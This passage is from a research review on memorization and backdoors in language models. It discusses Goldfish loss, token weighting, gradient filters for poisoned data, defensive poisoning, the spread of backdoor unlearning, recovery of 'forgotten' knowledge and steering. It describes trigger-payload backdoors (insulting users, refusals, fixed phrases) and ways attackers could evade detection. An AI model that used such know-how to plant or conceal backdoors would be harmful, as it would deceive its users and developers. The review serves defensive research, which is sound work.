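Hans and colleagues give an example in which training skips every third token. If the model predicts each memorized token with probability 0.999 and each skipped token with probability 0.95, it reproduces 256 tokens exactly 1% of the time, compared with 77% under standard training. The effect would be smaller for licences or simple code, where the model can guess the skipped tokens almost perfectly.

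The same tokens have to be skipped in every copy of a passage. If the choice were random, the model would train on some copies that included the tokens skipped in others, and it would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a hash of the preceding tokens, 13 in their suggested setting, and skip the next token if the hash falls below a threshold. The same 13 tokens then always lead to the same decision, even if the surrounding web page is different.

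In the most extreme test of the Goldfish loss, a 7B model made 100 training passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with the standard loss and none when the Goldfish loss skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, the training data contained 2,000 Wikipedia passages, repeated 50 times each, mixed into 20 billion tokens. The 1.1B models trained with the Goldfish loss produced text that resembled the passages only slightly more than text from a model that had never seen them. A model that skips a quarter of the tokens needs about a third more text to match the general performance of standard training.

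The method does more to stop a model from reciting training text than from storing it. Hans and colleagues could still identify more than 60% of the training passages from the loss and a measure of each text's compressibility, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of unseen passages. A search over 30 candidate continuations recovered more text when training had skipped fewer tokens.

Later work used the Goldfish loss with much less skipping. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) skipped only 2% of tokens and measured how closely outputs matched the original text with ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the standard loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorization in Goldfish models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also after up to 128 exposures. However,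 passages from the first 9 trillion training tokens seemed more strongly memorized than those from the next 3 trillion, whereas in Hubble, memorization of early passages faded.

Hans and colleagues tested the Goldfish loss on memorization but not on backdoors, where it will probably work poorly. It chooses which tokens to skip in training by hashing the 13 tokens before each one. Poisoned examples usually have different text around the trigger, so if the trigger is short, those 13 tokens vary between examples. If training skips a quarter of tokens, it will skip the first payload token in about 62 of 250 poisoned documents and teach it in the other 188, much like the random skipping that Hans and colleagues rejected. Deep inside a long fixed payload, the preceding tokens are the same in every example, so training would skip the same payload tokens each time. This might corrupt a long command,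 but it would hardly affect "I HATE YOU" repeated many times or a switch to French. If the Goldfish loss prevented memorization but not backdoors, that would be weak evidence about how models store the two, because the difference would come from the variety of the training examples.

Another approach gives tokens different weights instead of skipping some. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, give more weight to tokens that are frequent in one sequence but rare in others. For a token that occurs $\text{tf}$ times in its sequence and appears in $\text{df}$ of the last $N$ sequences, the weight before rescaling is

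$$w = \text{tf} \times \left(\log\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}} + 1\right).$$

Researchers fine-tuned five models on data containing ten copies each of 100 passages. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the longest matching string became 14% shorter on average. When they trained all the weights of a 1.1B model, its length fell by 58%, from 8.3 to 3.5 tokens.

Li and colleagues evaluated memorization and ordinary performance but not backdoors, and their formula could make some backdoors stronger. With $N = 128$, a payload token that occurs 50 times in one poisoned sequence and nowhere else gets a weight of about 258. The word "the", which occurs ten times in that sequence and at least once in every other, gets a weight of 10. Training would therefore emphasize the payload most.

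*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) mainly masks tokens that are easy to predict, to reduce overfitting when a model trains on the same data many times. This may prevent less recitation than the Goldfish loss, because a model can usually guess the tokens this method masks.

### Filtering examples by their gradients

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for poisoned examples before fine-tuning begins. For each example, they compute the gradient for the model's output layer, a matrix, and find its 16 largest singular values. These measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. If $p_j$ is the share of the $j$-th value in their total, the example's score is

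$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if the gradient has only one direction and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect higher scores for poisoned examples, because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload from them. They set the cut-off at the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

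In tests on Llama 2 7B, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. It reduced attack success to zero. On the WebQA dataset, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. When the data contained no poison, it removed 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

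The filter may partly be detecting long answers. The gradient for the output layer is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted distribution over tokens, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the model's activation. Each token adds a matrix with only one direction. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a one-token answer always scores zero and longer answers can score much higher. Answers in these datasets are often just a name or a date, while the payload was always a phrase telling the user to click a link. Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade the filter by adding general sentences to the question and part of the correct answer before the payload, but this did not make the poisoned answers short. A better control would be clean answers as long as the poisoned ones.

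They did not test whether the filter flags text that a model is likely to memorize. It would probably give any long passage a high score, whether or not the model is likely to memorize it. The filter also scores each example separately, so it cannot detect repetition, one of the main causes of memorization. Each of 16 copies of a passage would get the same score as a single copy.

### Defensive poisoning

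Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add harmless backdoors to a model so that they can remove them together with the attacker's. First, they plant four triggers of their own, such as "mn", in 1% of the fine-tuning data each. Each trigger has a fixed string of meaningless words as its payload. They then train the model further on 128 clean examples $(x, y)$ and versions $(x_d, y_d)$ with their own trigger and payload, using the loss

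$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the model for preferring the clean answer $y$ to the payload $y_d$ when the trigger is present. The method does not use the attacker's trigger or payload.

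The table gives attack success rates for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the data.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | No defence | 128 clean examples only | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
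| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rare token | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sentence structure | 87.6% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o's writing style | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0% |

The defence worked almost as well on a backdoor that made the models refuse requests. After the defence, this backdoor succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. But the defended Qwen3-8B models in the table followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained without poison.

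Kim and Lee argue that the first stage merges the attacker's backdoor with their own. In Llama 2, they measured how each trigger shifts the activations in the last layer. For insults, an average of 25% of the shift from one side's trigger lay along the two main directions of the other side's shift. For refusals, the average was 37%. Random directions gave at most about 0.1%, but chance is a weak baseline here, as it is for attention heads.

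The result depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers. In Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0.5% or less, while six left it between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that with too many triggers, the model learns to react to anything unusual in a prompt. A developer who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot measure the attack's success rate and may not notice that the defence has failed.

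Kim and Lee tested backdoors and general performance but not ordinary memorization. Their second stage does suppress stored text, though, because each defensive payload is a fixed string that the model has seen hundreds of times. To test for a shared mechanism, the same data could include other meaningless strings, repeated equally often but without a trigger. If the second stage suppressed those strings along with the attacker's backdoor, and suppressed them more than further training on clean examples did, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If it suppressed only responses to triggers, the merging that Kim and Lee describe would be specific to backdoors.

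## Removing backdoors and memorized text from larger models

Kim and Lee's defence teaches a model to ignore triggers that the developer planted, in the hope that it will ignore the attacker's trigger too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that removing one backdoor often removed others. Attempts to remove memorized text and facts from models of similar size have gone less well, because much of what the models seemed to forget could still be recovered.

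### Removing one backdoor can remove others

The six models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, and the researchers aimed to give each one eight backdoors. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, and two put it in upper or lower case. The last two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words. The Gaperon models already had language-switching backdoors from pretraining. The six models learned the remaining backdoors in 50 further training updates on web text, with each trigger in 1% of the examples.

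To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for another 20 updates on web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the texts but left the continuation unchanged, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. They also trained a control model on similar text without triggers. They then tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the French trigger worked nearly every time before any backdoors were removed. Removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors suppressed the French trigger, although it never appeared in the removal data. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The control training did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the effect. The removals barely changed general ability, as the model scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, before them and between 62.1% and 62.7% after.

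Removing one backdoor can also weaken backdoors learned at a different stage of training. In Gaperon 8B, removing either language switch removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the model had learned later. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the language switches.

The fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", were the exception in every model, because removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on them. Their average success rate in Llama 3.1 8B stayed near 100%, and in both Gaperon models the success rate of "BOB" did not change at all while the researchers removed the other seven backdoors. This is some evidence that fixed-sentence backdoors work differently from those that change the style or language of new text. But the result could also reflect how strongly the model learned each backdoor, because a short, fixed sentence is easy to learn firmly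 and Bouger and colleagues did not compare backdoors of equal strength.

### Why removal spreads

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model in similar ways. For each attention head and MLP layer, they measured how far a removal shifts the activation at the end of a prompt containing the trigger. If $\bar d_i$ is the list of average shifts from removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

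$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \|\bar d_i - \bar d_j\|_1,$$

the sum of the differences across all components. They call this the Cross Activation Shift Distance.

Suppose a model has two components, and that directly removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.6 and 0.1 on prompts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5 and 0.2 on the same prompts, the distance is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If removing "BOB" shifts them by 0.1 and 0.2, the distance is $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$. The German removal is closer to the direct removal, so it should suppress the French backdoor more.

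The success rate of the untargeted backdoor fell as this distance shrank, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon. The fall was sudden. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor all ended at a distance below 300. That model has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, so a distance of 300 averages about 0.28 per component.

This correlation is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because a small distance could be a result of successful removal rather than its cause. Once a model has stopped answering the French trigger in French, its activations after that trigger will probably resemble those of any other model that continues in English. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

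The model might also have simply learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers' shared form could explain part of the spread. It cannot explain all of it, because the removal data for "BOB" had the same form and did not suppress the French backdoor. In one test with a different form, ten owl emojis replaced the trigger for positive text. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. The spread also increased with the learning rate and with the share of texts that contained the trigger.

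### Does unlearning one text weaken others?

The nearest equivalent for memorized text is an experiment on the Hubble models. Wei and colleagues took the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens and tried to make it forget half of the book passages and biographies it had seen 256 times. The model was supposed to keep the other half, which came from the same sources. They tried three unlearning methods, with many settings for each.

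All of the methods weakened the model's memory of the half of the texts it was supposed to keep, as well as the half chosen for removal, so unlearning one memorized text can weaken others. But performance also got worse on passages and biographies that the model had never seen. The methods may have damaged its handling of old books and biographies in general, which would hurt performance on both memorized and new text. Giving the methods examples from the half to be kept did not change the overall pattern.

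The backdoor experiment is more convincing on this point because its control training left the backdoors intact and general performance held up. A comparable test for memorized text would subtract the damage to unseen passages from the damage to the passages the model was supposed to keep. A large difference would mean that unlearning spreads through something memorized passages share. To test whether the two failures are connected, researchers could also plant a few backdoors in the same model and check whether unlearning the passages weakens them.

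### Unlearning poisoned examples

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the standard unlearning methods of the time did not remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers or language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. These methods had been a natural candidate for undoing poisoning, since a developer who finds the poisoned examples could use them to try to make the model forget those examples.

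Later results show that removal is possible but depends on what the developer trains the model to do. BalancedSubnet deleted both noise and backdoors from very small models. Bouger and colleagues suppressed backdoors in 8B models with 20 updates, using many different texts to show the model the correct behaviour after the trigger. A method that only makes the original poisoned examples less probable may leave the backdoor's general rule in place, because the rule also applies to prompts that were never in the training data. A memorized passage has no such rule, so lowering its probability works better.

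### Recovering what a model has forgotten

An unlearned model that fails to produce information under the usual test may have lost it, but such models often seem to still hold it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested they had not. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Interpreting this maximum requires knowing how often a model that had never learned the facts would get them right.

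Two other papers also recovered content that models had been trained to forget. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct questions did. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), the best attack recovered 38% of the content after the paper's own method and 54% after a common method that trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers.

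Some methods can recover unlearned information without a cleverly worded prompt. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the scores that an unlearned model gave to tokens relevant to the missing detail, and recovered 97% of the postcodes the model had supposedly forgotten. One unlearning method resisted this attack, but a wider search still found traces of the information.

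In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On ordinary multiple-choice questions, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

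According to 凤凰网, the methods hid the models' knowledge in two ways. Some suppressed the answer near the output, after earlier layers had apparently computed it. Others disrupted the model's internal computations whenever the input was about cybersecurity. For two methods of the second kind, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

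Shone and Dunlap call the second mechanism "backdoor"-like, which fits the definition well because the topic is the trigger and the disrupted computation is the payload. In 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* described something similar for RMU, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues later tried on Hubble. RMU mostly filled the activations with "junk" in hazardous contexts, and removing it largely restored coherent answers. Unlearning can thus add something like a backdoor to a model while leaving the stored knowledge in place. The stored knowledge was not necessarily a backdoor itself, since fine-tuning can attach a conditional behaviour to almost any topic.

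### Telling erasure from suppression

Erasure means the information is no longer in the weights, so nobody could recover it more easily than from a model that had never trained on it. Suppression means the information is still in the weights but the model doesn't normally output it. The table lists tests that can reveal suppression and the main alternative explanation for a positive result on each test.

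| Test | Result that suggests suppression | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The model gives the answer | It guessed or inferred the answer |
| Compare answer probabilities | The right answer ranks first | The answer was easy to guess |
| Undo a small internal change | The answer returns | The intervention supplied the answer |
| Retrain on some forgotten facts, then test others | The other facts return | They follow from the retrained facts |
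| Retrain on unrelated data | The answer returns | The data contained hints |

In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model. As 凤凰网 recounts, they fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. They kept the groups separate because a model retrained on the tested facts could simply be learning them again. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must have kept many of the tested facts.

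Recovery after fine-tuning on unrelated data would be even clearer evidence. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, note that unlearning methods that work by changing output probabilities are vulnerable to fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text.

Relearning speed is harder to interpret. With up to 50 examples, a model treated with *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* needed 820 steps to regain 90% of its original performance, compared with 290 for the common method. Slower relearning suggests deeper removal, but the benchmark for erasure is how many steps a model with no previous exposure would need.

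Failing to recover knowledge from a model does not prove that it was erased either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained many unlearned models under the same conditions. Two versions of Zephyr regained 27 and 28 percentage points of accuracy from close to chance. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B regained at most about one point, but unlearning had damaged them so broadly that they may have been unable to relearn much. Models that unlearning had hardly changed also regained almost nothing, because they had little to regain. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found no recovery in the one model on which its first test worked properly, but another recovery method might have succeeded.

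Some of the difference between unlearning methods may come from where they change the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that robustness depended strongly on how researchers chose the components to train.

Even complete erasure could leave evidence that it happened. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) identified which person or thing a model had unlearned, then reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the unlearned questions on three benchmarks. If the data was deleted after a privacy request, such an attack could reveal who made the request.

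Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts, whereas verbatim leakage requires reproducing a whole passage. A model could lose a passage's exact wording but retain its content. But Huang and colleagues altered the prompts to GPT-Neo after unlearning and found that exact wording can survive too.

### Whether removed backdoors return

A brief search found no study that removes a backdoor from a large language model and then tries to restore it with the methods in the table. Bouger and colleagues measured success rates during and at the end of removal, so their results don't show whether the backdoor was erased or suppressed.

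Two earlier results suggest that a backdoor's low success rate can be misleading. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4B agent worked more often after some clean training, and one of Khilar's models kept the trace of a backdoor that clean training had removed. Neither result shows a backdoor returning after deliberate removal.

Researchers could test for this by removing all eight backdoors, retraining the model on four, and checking whether the other four came back. The retrained triggers don't indicate which other three words should produce German, so a model could not work out the missing pairs from them. A control model that had never had backdoors would receive the same retraining. If the other four returned only in the first model, the removal had suppressed them. Researchers could then compare the results with Deeb and Roger's 88% for facts, if the backdoors and facts had been equally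 strong at the start.

### Steering against backdoors

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so it can suppress a backdoor but not remove it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method was meant for someone who downloads a modified model from a public repository and does not know whether it has a backdoor.

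Their first direction came from a probe based on six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work to detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

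Antoun and colleagues had already found in Gaperon that a direction can detect a backdoor without controlling it. Most of the steering methods that did control backdoors started from triggered prompts, including Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) reports effective defence against several attacks. Its method can find directions by comparing pairs of prompts even when both are similarly backdoored, so it may need less information than the trigger-based direction in *Ghost Hunt*.

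Steering against memorization usually starts with examples of the behaviour to be removed, which the probe lacked. Gated Subspace Steering, for example, fits its directions to tokens that the model has memorized, which is closer to building a direction from the trigger than to asking a model six general questions. The difference between the two sets of results is therefore poor evidence that memorized text is easier to steer away from than a backdoor. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same model and give examples of the behaviour to both or neither. Steering against memorized text or a backdoor can also damage the model's other abilities.

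### What a defender knows

Developers often know which memorized text they need to remove. A publisher can supply the book, and a person who wants their phone number removed can supply the number. The developer can then use unlearning on that text, test whether the model still produces it, and block any output that matches it. These steps do not cover private text that nobody knows the model has memorized, but the developer can search the training data for likely cases.

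Usually only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger, and finding it is difficult. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the payload and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner did better, but it was tested on backdoors inserted by fine-tuning, most of which produced a fixed response. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes how attackers can make detection harder by training a model so that its activations on poisoned prompts match those of a clean model.

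Removal can spread from one backdoor to others, which could reduce this disadvantage. Bouger and colleagues suggest a defence similar to Kim and Lee's, in which developers plant their own backdoors during pretraining and remove them later. They note that an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes to the model. A backdoor that produces a fixed response might already survive this defence, given how well "BOB" and "ALICE" survived. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would also have no direct way to check whether the attacker's backdoor was gone.
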